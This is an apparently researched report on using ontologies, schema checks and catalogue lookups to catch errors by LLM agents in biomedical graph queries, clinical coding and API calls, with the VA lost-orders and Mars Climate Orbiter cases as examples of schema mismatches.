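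The ontology may have contributed little even to the gain of 12 answers. The specific message did no better overall than the generic request to re-check, because it led the agent to correct more wrong answers but also to spoil more correct ones. Since the flags were hardly better than random, the agent might have improved as much by retrying the same number of answers chosen at random. The researchers didn't run that comparison, and the insurance experiment lacked a similar one.

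### Planted errors are much easier to catch

Orzechowski and colleagues also planted errors in correct queries. They invented identifiers, swapped one class or relation for another, and changed the meaning of a query while keeping its form, for instance by replacing a minimum with a maximum. This gave them 9,753 faulty queries whose answers had changed. They used 3,630 correct queries to count false alarms.

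The checks performed far better on these planted errors. The curated ontology caught 60.1% of them and the data-derived ontology caught 75.6%. Retrying any query that returned no results caught 79.2%, with no false alarms and no ontology. Most planted errors produce a query that matches nothing in the database, but the models' own wrong queries nearly always return plausible rows, so the empty-result rule caught only 2.5% of real wrong answers. A vendor who tests a check only on planted errors could report a catch rate several times higher than customers will see.

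Results also differ by type of error. The curated ontology caught 77.4% of invented identifiers and 55.3% of swapped types. The curated, data-derived and masked ontologies all missed every change of meaning.

The study's registered comparisons came from this part. Averaged over questions, the curated ontology flagged 8.6 percentage points more of the correct queries than the data-derived ontology did, and 15.7 points more than the masked ontologies did. These are the study's firmest results, although they cover only one database. The rates on real answers and all the results from other databases are exploratory.

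Two features of the design favor the data-derived ontology. It summarizes the patterns that occur at least five times in the data, so it can't flag any of them. The researchers also used it to choose which types to swap, so nearly all of the swaps created patterns that the data doesn't contain. The data-derived ontology caught 22.3 percentage points more of the swaps than the curated one. This lead came from swaps between distantly related types, and there was no clear difference for closely related types.

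Wrong SQL queries also tend to run without an error message. In the pilot experiments in *ErrorLLM* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), only about 3% of them caused one. Fixed rules that compared queries with the database schema raised the share detected to 6.5%, without flagging any correct queries. The rules probably avoided false alarms because a SQL database can't hold values in a column that its schema doesn't declare, whereas a graph can use relations that its ontology doesn't mention.

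### Why the curated check flags correct answers

Orzechowski and colleagues switched on the curated ontology's rules one type at a time. Checks on class membership alone caught 3.1% of the real wrong answers and flagged 0.6% of the correct ones. Domain and range rules raised these figures to 8.0% and 8.8%, so they increased the false-alarm rate more than the catch rate. Disjointness rules changed nothing. Requiring the ontology to declare every term raised the figures to the final 18.9% and 16.8%.

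Two annotators then looked at 32 false alarms from UniProt and three other public graphs. They agreed that 17 came from terms the ontology didn't declare and 11 from a closed-world reading. The agent's answer was correct in every case.

UniProt's own pages contain an example that would cause trouble under a closed-world reading. The ontology gives the relation `complete` the domain Taxon, but UniProt's summary of its data lists `complete` among the relations of proteins. Suppose a user asks which proteins have this mark, and the agent writes:

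```
SELECT ?protein WHERE {
  ?protein a up:Protein .
  ?protein up:complete true .
}
```

The query fits the data. An OWL reasoner would also accept it and conclude that each of these proteins is also a taxon. This conclusion is biologically odd, but it isn't a contradiction because the ontology doesn't declare proteins and taxa disjoint. A closed-world check flags the query because it has a protein where the rule requires a taxon.

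Other disagreements are contradictions under any reading. The ontology defines the values of `maximum`, the wavelength a protein absorbs most strongly, as floating-point numbers, but all 139 values in the data are integers. A strict check flags this difference, though it wouldn't matter to a biologist. The table shows the disagreements on three graphs and the share of correct answers that the curated check flagged. The ranges cover six models because the seventh gave too few correct answers to count.

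| Graph | Where the ontology and the data disagree | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| UniProt | `maximum` has the wrong number type, and five properties that allow one value per record sometimes have two | 15–19% |
| Rhea, a public database of biochemical reactions | The ontology omits four properties, each of which the data uses at least 15,000 times | 23–63% |
| A private graph of nearly a billion triples | 94.2% of triples use an identifier other than the ontology's own, and 19.9% use a term with no counterpart in it | 56–73% |

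The private graph is probably the closest of the three to what a company would have. Most of its mismatches are simple renamings, so the obvious remedy is to match the names. An expert did this for 115 terms in three hours, but false alarms then rose to between 70% and 85% of correct answers. Orzechowski and colleagues don't explain the increase. The ontology's domain and range rules may have begun to apply to data they had not covered before. Nobody outside the project can repeat this test, because the graph isn't public.

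On the same private graph, the data-derived ontology flagged almost no correct answers. It has an advantage because it summarizes the data and so can't conflict with it. The insurance ontology had a similar advantage, because data.world's own mapping determined which terms appeared in the graph. This may partly explain why domain rules were so useful there and so unreliable on UniProt.

An industry ontology that someone else maintains has no such guarantee. Orzechowski and colleagues suggest that publishers compare their ontology with an automatic summary of the data before each release. A company that adopts an outside ontology could do the same before using it to check an agent's answers. This needs data, so at least this part of the work can't be finished before the system exists.

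### Why wrong answers pass

The annotators also examined 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged. They agreed on the cause for 41 of them: 21 took a wrong path through the graph, and 13 used a wrong filter or scope. Even with a perfect ontology, checking types could have detected almost none of the 64.

In UniProt, for example, a protein has a recommended name and may have several alternative names. In the ontology, `recommendedName` and `alternativeName` have the same domain and range. If a user asks for the recommended name and the agent's query uses `alternativeName`, the types all fit, but the query returns a list of synonyms. A checker can't detect this error unless it also has the user's question.

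The same problem occurs in SQL. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025) collects 999 queries that don't match the questions they are supposed to answer and sorts their errors into nine types.

A language model can compare the query with the question. Orzechowski and colleagues used the agent's own model as a judge and gave it the question, the query, the results and the answer. They also reran two existing checks, the eight rules that Allemang and Sequeda published in 2024 and the query validator of SPARQL-LLM. SPARQL-LLM is a question-answering system from the SIB Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, one of the institutes behind UniProt. In the last column, zero means a check's flags were right as often as random flags would be.

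| Check | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Advantage over random flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | +1.6 points |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | +14.4 points |
| Model as judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | +15.8 points |
| 2024 rules, all eight | 87.8% | 90.2% | −0.4 points |
| 2024 rules, first six | 34.8% | 22.1% | +6.9 points |
| SPARQL-LLM validator | 5.5% | 6.5% | −2.0 points |

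The judge caught twice as many wrong answers as the curated ontology, with about the same rate of false alarms. It also caught all 41 of the planted changes of meaning it was given.

Acting on the judge's flags made the results worse, however. Given the judge's reasons, the agents corrected 40 wrong answers but spoiled 83 correct ones. Given the curated check's messages, they corrected 28 and spoiled 5. Hong and colleagues describe a similar effect in SQL, where a model told to correct a query tends to change it even if it was right. When they added a self-correction step to one system, its accuracy fell from 71.4% to 61.3%. It isn't clear why the ontology's false alarms did so much less damage. One possible reason is that an agent can run a query to check a complaint that a relation doesn't exist, but it can't test a judge's opinion about what a question means.

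Models also differ a lot as judges. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) gave several older models 15 correct graph queries each. Two models flagged none, while another flagged 47%.

The full set of 2024 rules did very badly on the UniProt test because its last two rules, written with business users in mind, reject internal identifiers. The test requires identifiers, so a correct query usually breaks those rules. The other six rules beat random flags by a wider margin than the researchers' own curated check did. The rerun therefore shows that a rule written for one kind of user can reject nearly everything when the task changes, but not that the rules failed on the insurance data.

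SPARQL-LLM's validator compares queries with a schema drawn from the data. Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2026) found in *SPARQL-LLM* that their system was less accurate without the validator, which seems to conflict with the validator's poor result here. But they used an older and smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, and scored final answers on other databases. Their validation step also relays syntax errors and database failures, which weaker models probably cause more often. Both findings could be true if validation mainly helps a model produce a query that runs.

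### Ontologies for less than a dollar

Each ontology that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote for UniProt cost between $0.39 and $0.98. The curated ontology cost the researchers nothing, because UniProt had already paid for the experts' work.

The low price doesn't mean that the model replaced those experts, because the masked ontologies are in effect edited summaries of the data. The three ontologies kept 87–90% of the domain and range pairs in the data summary and added no new ones. Opus did add disjointness rules, 759 in one case, but they led to no extra flags. The masked ontologies raise few false alarms partly because they rule out little.

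Quality also varied when Opus saw UniProt's real names. Two of its three unmasked ontologies caught 6.7% and 8.6% of real wrong answers, with false-alarm rates of 3.2% and 6.6%. The third, generated by the same model with the same instructions, caught 43.4% but also flagged 24.3% of the correct answers. The choice of model made a bigger difference. Ontologies by two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, flagged about 60% of the untouched correct queries, while those by Opus flagged about 10%. A company that generates an ontology this way would need a set of questions with known answers to test how well it works, and writing those questions could easily cost more than the ontology.

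### The same ontologies in the prompt

Orzechowski and colleagues also gave the agents the ontologies in their prompts, to help them write the query. The table shows how many answers each model got right.

| Model | No ontology | Curated | Data-derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 95.6% | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.7% | 93.8% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80.8% | 79.7% | 80.8% |
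| GLM-5.3-Flash | 82.4% | 86.5% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.2% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 15.7% | 44.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 1.6% | 5.9% | 9.0% |

The ontology roughly tripled Gemma's score but made almost no difference to Sonnet's. Across all seven models, scores were about two points higher with the data-derived ontology than with the curated one, a statistically significant difference in a registered comparison. On Rhea, however, the data-derived ontology had a clear advantage only with Gemma and Qwen3-Coder, the two weakest models.

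One explanation for Sonnet's score is that it already knows UniProt. When the researchers asked it to write queries without access to the database, 53.7% of the queries gave exactly the right result. Sonnet's accuracy without an ontology also dropped from 96.0% on Rhea to 68.3% on a copy of Rhea with meaningless names in place of the real ones. A company's internal database would also be unfamiliar, so the ontology might matter more there.

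The results on the private graph count against that expectation. Sonnet answered every question correctly with no ontology in the prompt, and Qwen3.8 got 98.1% right, although the models could answer almost none of the questions from memory. An agent that can run queries can inspect the data and work out its structure, at least when the names are informative. The brain-scan experiment also suggested that readable names matter. Sonnet's result weakens the claim that an ontology must come first for questions like these.

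Using the same ontology in the prompt and as the check makes the check less effective. The curated check caught 14.3 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers when the agent's prompt contained the curated ontology than when it contained the data-derived one. This is probably because an agent that has read the rules breaks them less often, leaving errors that the rules can't detect. The researchers think a developer would probably put the data-derived ontology in the prompt and use the curated one as the check. With that arrangement, a retry raised accuracy on UniProt by one point on average but lowered Qwen3.8's accuracy on a graph of corporate data by 3.8 points.

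### Questions that people wrote

Agents that score above 95% make few errors for a check to catch. The template questions are also unusually clear, because the researchers rejected any whose answer changed under another plausible reading. They therefore also tested Sonnet and Qwen3.8 on 170 UniProt questions written by people and published by SIB. Sonnet got 11.8% right and Qwen3.8 got 9.0%. Strict marking may explain some of the drop, since an answer had to match the expected result exactly, and a question in ordinary language may not specify everything the answer should include. The gap is still so large that the template scores are weak evidence of how well these agents would serve a working biologist.

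The curated ontology did better on these questions. It caught 34.3% of Sonnet's wrong answers and flagged 11.7% of the correct ones, and its flags were right 8.7 percentage points more often than random flags. The judge caught 53.2% of the wrong answers and flagged 8.3% of the correct ones. Both false-alarm rates are rough because there were few correct answers. On human-written questions about Rhea, whose ontology has no domain or range rules, the curated check did no better than chance.

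The data-derived ontology raised no false alarms on Sonnet's answers to the UniProt questions, but it caught only 0.8% of the wrong ones. It flags only patterns that are rare or absent in the data, so it can miss a query that uses common patterns but answers a different question from the one asked.

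## Clinical codes: language models using ICD and SNOMED CT

Advocates of industry standards often cite health care because hospitals in many countries already share vocabularies. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) sorts diagnoses into categories for statistics and payment. Clinicians use SNOMED CT to record what they found in an individual patient, in much finer detail.

The World Health Organization maintains ICD. Some countries publish their own versions, such as the American ICD-10-CM, which hospitals in Taiwan also use. SNOMED International, an organisation of member countries, maintains SNOMED CT.

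### One diagnosis in both systems

ICD-10-CM lists acute appendicitis as K35 in its chapter on digestive diseases. K35 isn't specific enough for a bill, so the coder needs a longer code, such as K35.80 for an acute case with no further details. If the record doesn't show that the case was acute, the coder uses K37, "unspecified appendicitis". ICD needs leftover categories like these because every case has to be counted under some code, or the totals would be wrong. Software can tell from K37's position that it is a digestive disease, but it can't tell from the code that anything is inflamed.

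SNOMED CT gives appendicitis the concept number 74400008. SNOMED International's *Appendix D* contains its definition, which looks like this in simplified notation:

```
appendicitis  ===  disorder of appendix, with
                     associated morphology = inflammation
                     finding site          = appendix structure
```

"Disorder of appendix" is the parent concept, and the two lines below it are attributes. The sign `===` means the definition is sufficient, so anything that fits it is appendicitis or a kind of appendicitis. The attributes have ranges, like the relations in the insurance ontology. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Concept Model* requires a finding site to be a body structure, so "inflammation" is not a valid value for it.

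SNOMED CT is therefore both a terminology and an ontology, and its publisher distributes the definitions in OWL. ICD is a terminology with a hierarchy of categories. Most of the tests below use ICD or a similar classification because hospitals and health systems use those codes for reporting and billing.

### Writing codes from memory

*Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2024) tested the simplest way to get a code from a language model, which is to ask for one. The study gave each of several models from 2023 the official description of a code and asked for the code. That should be easier than real coding, because the model doesn't have to read a patient's notes.

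The test included 15,950 ICD-10-CM codes from a year of records at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. GPT-4 did best, with 33.9% right, while Llama 2 got 1.5%. About 12% of GPT-4's answers were codes that don't exist, and about 54% were real but incorrect codes. Two physicians reviewed a sample that included 46 of GPT-4's wrong answers and judged 11 of them to be equivalent to the right code or correct but too general.

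GPT-4 did much better on common codes. It got 75.5% right on 200 codes that the researchers sampled according to how often the hospitals used them. Common codes probably appear next to their descriptions in training data far more often than rare ones do.

Models also write in tokens, or word fragments, whose boundaries don't follow the structure of a code. A model can learn that ICD-10-CM codes have a letter, some digits and a point, and then complete a code it has only partly learned with plausible digits. This fits the finding that in 42% of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM codes, the first three characters were right and the fourth was wrong. Other errors are harder to explain. For nearly all the models, the wrong medical procedure code repeated most often was 84120, a urine test for porphyrins, and Soroush and colleagues found no pattern behind such repetitions.

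Training a language model on ontology codes mostly improves its recall of those codes and helps little with others. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Reframing ontology fact acquisition during large language model fine-tuning*, studied identifiers from two biomedical ontologies, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia (loss of coordination). The small model Llama-3.1-8B initially got 5.6% of a sample from the Gene Ontology right. After training on half of the sample, it got 61.8% of that half right, but only 11.2% of the withheld half. The identifiers are arbitrary, so learning one is little help in guessing another. The training also introduced errors, and the model gave wrong answers at some later stage for 24 of the 44 identifiers it had right at the start.

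Today's models are far larger than Llama-3.1-8B and much newer than GPT-4, and may well have memorized more codes. But memorized codes also go out of date, because the authorities regularly revise the catalogues.

### Searching first, then choosing

The usual remedy is to stop relying on the model's memory. It has four steps:

1. Extract an expression from the record, such as "chest pain".
2. Search the catalogue for entries with a similar meaning. In the International Classification of Primary Care (ICPC-2), the candidates for chest pain include K01 for pain from the heart, L04 for muscles and bones, R01 for the respiratory system, and A11 for unspecified pain.
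3. Give the candidates to a language model, which chooses one or none.
4. Look up the chosen code in the catalogue and reject it if it isn't there.

de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models as medical code selectors*, tested the choosing step with 33 models. They took 437 expressions in Brazilian Portuguese that people had typed into a search engine for ICPC-2, a system with about 1,300 categories. Experienced coders had marked the acceptable codes for each. The researchers' search engine compared each expression with 73,563 terms from an official thesaurus, which includes technical words, everyday words and acronyms. The models received between 10 and 200 of the nearest results.

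The table shows F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. A model loses points for choosing a wrong code and for choosing none when the list contained a correct one.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| gpt-4o from memory | 0.43 |
| First search result, with no language model | 0.80 |
| Best model choosing from the results (gpt-4.5-preview) | 0.87 |

Invented codes almost vanished, and most models chose only from the list. But most of the gain in accuracy came from the search engine. Taking its first result without using a model scored nearly twice as high as gpt-4o did without search results, and the best model scored only 0.07 higher than that first result. With search results in its prompt, gpt-4o's score rose by between 0.27 and 0.31 but stayed below that of the first search result.

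The terminology succeeded here without formal definitions, since the search engine matched words by meaning and used no parents, attributes or rules. The result can't show that agents in health care need a standard, because the task was to produce ICPC-2 codes. An agent that summarises a patient's history might not need ICPC-2.

The same remedy worked on longer texts at University Hospital Essen in Germany. In *Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models*, Eryılmaz, Arzideh and colleagues (2026) trained a model to extract diagnoses, drugs and procedures from discharge letters. The system then looked up the ten nearest catalogue entries for each item, and a small model picked one. If even the nearest entry was a poor match, the system kept the original code.

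On synthetic letters, this lookup step raised the F1 score for complete ICD codes from 0.73 to 0.87. The score for the ICD chapter, the broadest level, stayed at about 0.96. The model was therefore already identifying the general type of disease, and the lookup mostly corrected the later characters of the code, where GPT-4 had also made errors. The size of the gain is uncertain because Eryılmaz and colleagues elsewhere give the model's score before correction as 0.84.

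Clinicians and a medical student also checked the system's output on 30 real letters. They counted an item as correct only if every part of it was right, including the name, code and date. By this measure, 79% of the main diagnoses and 61% of the procedures were correct.

### Rules that the catalogue leaves out

Procedure codes are harder partly because one operation can need several of them. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* (Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 100 reports of operations on meningiomas, tumours of the membranes around the brain. For each operation, the model had to give every applicable code from OPS, the German procedure catalogue. Its answer for a report counted as correct only if the codes covered the main procedure and every extra, such as the use of a microscope or nerve monitoring.

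The researchers repeated the test with different files attached to the prompt. One was the OPS catalogue. Another gave rules for when to use each of the most common codes in these operations. A third listed phrases from 50 earlier reports with their corresponding codes.

| Files given to GPT-5 | Reports with all codes right | Total mistakes | Invented or misapplied codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 132 | 105 |
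| Catalogue | 44 | 78 | 51 |
| Sample phrases | 70 | 35 | 2 |
| Coding rules | 79 | 21 | 8 |
| All three | 86 | 14 | 6 |

The catalogue halved the number of invented and misapplied codes, but the number of fully correct reports stayed the same. One reason may be that GPT-5 received all 662 pages of it instead of a shortlist from a search. Lehmann and colleagues suggest another reason, that the catalogue describes the codes without explaining how to interpret them. The coding rules do explain this, and they raised the number of correct reports by 35. The further rise from 79 to 86 with all three files could be due to chance.

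For comparison, the surgeons' own coding was fully correct in 69% of cases in the team's previous study, which used looser criteria. The new study covers one type of operation at one hospital and uses that hospital's final coding as the standard for correctness. Rules that work well there might need changes elsewhere.

The national standard was not enough by itself here, much like the industry schema in the insurance experiment. It lacked a local explanation of how to use it, which Lehmann and colleagues supplied in a file for the model to read, without an ontology language or a reasoner. This was enough for a large gain, but they didn't compare the file with a formal version, so we don't know whether formality would have added anything.

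### Real codes for the wrong condition

A catalogue lookup tests only whether a code exists, so it catches every invented code but misses real codes applied to the wrong condition. Lehmann and colleagues counted both kinds of error and found that GPT-5 produced about 19 nonexistent codes and 16 misapplied ones per 100 reports, averaged over their five set-ups.

Once the model chooses from a list, nearly all the remaining errors are of the kind that a lookup passes. de Almeida and colleagues sorted the wrong codes in their test by cause:

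- In 49% of cases, an acceptable code was in the search results but the model chose a different one.
- In 35%, the expression was too vague for any code, and the model chose one anyway.
- In 16%, an acceptable code existed but the search hadn't found it.

The prompt allowed an empty answer, but the models seldom gave one, and some even chose a code for an unintelligible expression. A better search engine would mainly help with the last group, and de Almeida and colleagues estimate that a perfect one would raise scores by at most about 4%.

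Some misapplied codes describe the patient accurately. If a man admitted with a broken leg had appendicitis as a boy, his notes may mention it, and a model may add K37, the code for unspecified appendicitis, to the bill. K37 is a real code and he did have the disease, but coding guidelines allow earlier conditions only if they affect the present stay, so the code is wrong. A checker needs both the guideline and an understanding of the notes to find this error.

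Human coders also make such errors, and they disagree with each other. de Almeida and colleagues cite a study in which 23 clinicians coded simulated cases and only about half of their codes were appropriate. Their own test data also had mistakes. For "uso de droga" (drug use), the coders had accepted only one of two reasonable codes, which the researchers noticed when they read a model's reasoning. For "uso irregular de medicamento" (irregular use of a medicine), the coders followed an unwritten convention and chose A23, a code for risk factors, although nothing in the thesaurus connects the two. Even a very good model may therefore be unable to score close to 1 on such data.

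### A coding assistant in a Taiwanese hospital

Hospital staff can review a model's codes before billing. Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, studied this arrangement at a medical centre in Kaohsiung. Professional coders in Taiwan average 22 minutes coding each hospital stay. The researchers trained BioMistral, a medical model with seven billion parameters, on about 100,000 of the hospital's discharge summaries. The model generated codes from its training, without searching a catalogue.

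The trial ran from October to December 2024. Ten coders alternated weekly between working alone and working with one of three AI models, and together they coded 10,688 summaries. They were faster with each of the models than without AI. The share of summaries coded with AI help rose from 37% in October to 91% in December, although this may partly reflect the weekly schedule, which determined who had AI help and when.

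Faster coding did not reliably indicate better suggestions. Coders saved the most time with PubMedGPT-2, although its F1 score on the trial's records was 0.53, compared with at least 0.75 for BioMistral. HAN, an older type of neural network, scored only 0.22, and the coders still worked faster with it than alone. Perhaps even a poor list of suggestions saves typing, or perhaps the coders accepted some suggestions too easily. Dai and colleagues write that accuracy held up, but when they compare manual and assisted work, they report time and not errors.

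Coders with less than ten years' experience were less satisfied than their senior colleagues. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that experienced coders can use the model to check their own work, while junior coders may be unsure how to judge its suggestions. An eleventh coder, who was close to retirement, refused to use the system and left the trial. With so few participants, these differences could reflect the individuals involved rather than their experience.

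The study also tested how well a model transfers between hospitals that share the same standards. When Dai and colleagues ran BioMistral on records from a hospital in Taitung, its F1 score was 0.64, compared with 0.78 in Kaohsiung. Both hospitals use ICD-10-CM and a standard format for discharge documents with the same headings. But doctors in Kaohsiung put most of the relevant diagnoses in one section, while those in Taitung spread them over several.

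ICD-10-CM changed during this work. The training records ended in early 2021 and didn't include Z86.16, the code for a past COVID-19 infection, so the models couldn't produce it. A nationwide move to a new version of ICD-10-CM then ended the trial early. A system that searches the current catalogue could offer new codes as soon as they appear, without the further training that a model would need to produce them unaided.

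### What SNOMED CT's formal definitions add

Definitions like the one for appendicitis, which nothing described so far has needed, mainly let software work out relationships that nobody entered by hand. In SNOMED International's example, the definition of keyhole surgery for a hernia listed only "procedure" as its parent, along with attributes for the method, the instrument and the opening in the tissue. From these, a reasoner placed the concept under four narrower parents, including "hernia repair" and "laparoscopic procedure". A hospital that searches for all hernia repairs will therefore find these operations.

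Clinicians can also combine concepts to describe something that has no concept of its own. For example, they can record an ulcer at a precise spot on the stomach wall, and the software will classify it as a gastric ulcer because the spot is part of the stomach. A plain list of terms would need a separate entry for every combination.

These inferences depend on the definitions, and many concepts lack a sufficient definition. "Atypical appendicitis" has the same attributes as ordinary appendicitis, so its definition doesn't express what makes it atypical. Software can't recognise new cases of it unless a person labels them.

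A definition that is sufficient to identify a disease can also leave out something true about it. SNOMED CT can define a gastric ulcer as an ulcer in the stomach. All gastric ulcers are in the stomach lining, but a search for diseases of the lining would miss them unless an author had added that fact.

An agent that has to find every patient with an inflammatory disease of the bowel could ask for the general concept and let the reasoner supply the hundreds of specific ones. Definitions might also help catch misapplied codes, such as one whose finding site is the stomach when the notes discuss only the appendix. None of the coding tests above covered this, and it wouldn't help with the man whose childhood appendicitis ended up on his bill.

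Research on language models has mostly used SNOMED CT as a list of terms. *Use of SNOMED CT in Large Language Models* (Chang and Sung, 2024) reviewed 37 studies from 2018 to 2023, most of which used BERT, an older kind of language model. The studies mainly used the names and synonyms of concepts, and Chang and Sung conclude that researchers had underused the relations between concepts. Only 19 studies compared results with and without SNOMED CT. Of these, 17 reported an improvement, but some gave only one measure of performance, which may have been the most favorable.

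A few studies did use the relations. One used them to label pairs of sentences as contradictory and then trained BERT on the result. BERT's score for detecting contradictions rose from 0.66 to 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing. The largest gain in the review was in translation from Basque to Spanish, where researchers used SNOMED CT's terms and relations to generate training sentences. Both studies used the relations to create training data, and neither ran a reasoner when the model gave its answers.

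Ali and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure, 98% accuracy, for a clinical question-answering system built on an RDF/OWL graph. A score like this measures the whole system, including the patient data, the queries and the language model. It supports the use of OWL only to the extent that a comparison model had the same patient facts in another form. The choice of comparison model also matters. In the protein study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 could work out the structure of a private graph without an ontology. A clinical graph would probably have a smaller advantage over an agent like that than over a model that has to answer from memory.

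## Lost medical orders and other schema mismatches

Health care's shared codes identify diagnoses and procedures, but they don't determine where a hospital's software sends an order. In October 2020, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) switched its medical center in Spokane, Washington, to a new electronic health record made by Cerner. By June 2021, the system had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders for scans, appointments and other care.

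The case is a well-documented schema mismatch, which is a difference between the vocabulary a system expects and the one its data or a partner system uses. It involved no language model, but it shows how such a mismatch can cause a silent failure.

### An order with no destination

*New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022), a report by the VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), traces the losses to a drop-down menu. A clinician ordering a follow-up visit, for example, had to choose a location for it. Cerner was responsible for mapping each kind of order to the locations that could receive it, but the menu listed every location at the facility, mapped or not. If the clinician chose an unmapped one, the software accepted the order, showed it as successful and put it in a list called the "unknown queue" instead of sending it to the clinic.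 Clinicians didn't know that the queue existed, and until March 2022 the VA's own staff couldn't produce a report of what was in it.

Four days after the switch, a radiology technician reported a lost order because patients were asking about scans that nobody had scheduled. The next day, Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 others. The eventual total was 8,531 radiology orders and 2,512 orders for other services.

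The OIG counts orders and harmful events but gives no total for patients, and one patient had 29 orders in the queue. VA clinicians reviewed 1,286 of the orders and identified 149 adverse events, classing two as major harm, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist ordered a follow-up appointment in four weeks for a homeless veteran at risk of suicide. Nobody scheduled it, and two weeks after the missed date the veteran called a crisis line and went into hospital. In a case classed as minor, a patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment.

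At first, staff could only cancel each lost order and enter it again. Cerner removed the unmapped locations from the menu in September 2021 and added an alert for clinicians in February 2022, but orders still reached the queue. In June 2022, the VA official in charge of the new system told the OIG that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average. The OIG had checked that morning and found 522 across six medical centers. The VA's written response gives 28 as the average for Spokane alone, which may explain part of the gap.

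That response disputes other findings too. The VA argued that the radiology orders shouldn't count as unfilled because they came from walk-in patients, and that the queue was a deliberate safety net for orders with errors. Local hospital leaders wanted to keep the queue once they knew how to use it. Both sides may be partly right, since a queue that someone checks daily is safer than losing the order altogether. But the OIG also found that the VA's old system handled the same situation better, because it alerted the clinician to an invalid order and wouldn't let anyone sign it.

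An ontology would have helped only if software had used it to check orders for missing information. Given a rule that every order has a receiving service, a closed-world check would flag an order with no service recorded, whereas an OWL reasoner would infer that some service had received it, much as the clinicians assumed. An industry standard would have helped less, because the missing facts were local. Another lost order concerned compression socks, and no standard could specify which clinic in Spokane measures patients for them.

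### Six kinds of mismatch

The unmapped locations are one of several kinds of mismatch. Three of the examples below come from a people-search service that *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested with AI agents.

| Kind of mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing term | The service has no department called `finance`, so a search for it finds nobody |
| Different name | The service uses `hr`, so a search for `human_resources` finds nobody |
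| Different granularity | A user wants information-security staff, but the service has only the broader `it` |
| Different unit | One program writes pound-seconds, and another reads the numbers as newton-seconds |
| Different version | A patient's record has the code for a past COVID-19 infection, which an older edition of ICD-10-CM lacks |
| Defined term with no data | A menu offers a clinic that can't receive the order |

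NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 after a unit mismatch in its navigation data. During the nine-month flight, the spacecraft often fired its thrusters to remove spin that had built up in its internal flywheels. Each firing also pushed it slightly off course, so software on the ground calculated the push and wrote it to a file for the navigators. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found that the file gave the push in pound-seconds, while the navigators' models expected newton-seconds. One pound-second is 4.45 newton-seconds, so the models underestimated every push by that factor.

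Each error was small, but the firings happened 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected, because sunlight pressed unevenly on the spacecraft's lopsided solar array. The planned closest approach to Mars was 226 km, and the lowest survivable altitude was 80 km. NASA later put the actual closest approach at 57 km. Some of the navigators' calculations had shown the spacecraft passing too close to the planet, but the team never resolved the discrepancy.

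The two sides had already agreed on an interface document that required metric units. According to a NASA (2009) safety message, neither the programmers nor the testers used the document properly, and investigators found no evidence of a complete end-to-end test. A basic ontology check might also have missed the error, because a rule that requires only a number would accept a value in pound-seconds. To catch the mismatch, the rule has to name the required unit and the file has to state which unit it contains.

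### What agents do with an empty result

An agent that calls an outside service has the same difficulty as the clinician in Spokane. It sends a request, and the reply looks normal whether or not the service understood it. Li and colleagues made these four requests to the people-search service, which expects company sizes with a comma:

| Seniority | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
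| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | none given | 160,884 |

None of the replies contained an error message. The second, an empty list, suggests that no company of that size has a vice president. In the third, the service ignored the size because of the hyphen and returned 160,884 names, the same total as when the request included no size. That failure is probably worse, because it won't make anyone suspicious, as an empty list might.

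Li and colleagues then gave twelve language models ordinary tasks that avoided the service's own terms. The service's documentation for the department field gives only one example, "executive", out of at least 18 accepted values, and the models failed to choose an accepted value in all 88 attempts. Two other fields had their values written out in the description, and there the models' requests failed silently in only 9 of 178 attempts. When the researchers moved the lists into the schema as a formal set of permitted values, failures fell to 0 of 89 on the department field and 1 of 176 on the other two fields.

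Most of the benefit therefore came from stating the vocabulary at all, and an ordinary sentence was nearly as good as a formal list. A formal list also lets software reject values that aren't on it. In a separate test, the researchers sent deliberately altered requests to 27 vendors. When the schema declared the rule that a request broke, an error came back in all 111 cases. When only the prose stated the rule, 44 of 61 requests failed silently.

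Li and colleagues acknowledge that they are affiliated with Monid, the company whose platform they used to reach these services, which is a competing interest. Monid's validator produced 110 of the 111 errors. The result is still plausible, since a validator can't enforce a rule stated only in prose. The 88 failures are narrow evidence because they all concern one field at one vendor. When the researchers tried two more vendors, no request wrongly returned an empty result.

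The problem could still be widespread. Li and colleagues examined 2,501 public descriptions of such services, containing 721,320 fields. Only 7.5% of the fields had a formal list of permitted values, and 40.1% of the descriptions included at least one rule in prose that was missing from the schema.

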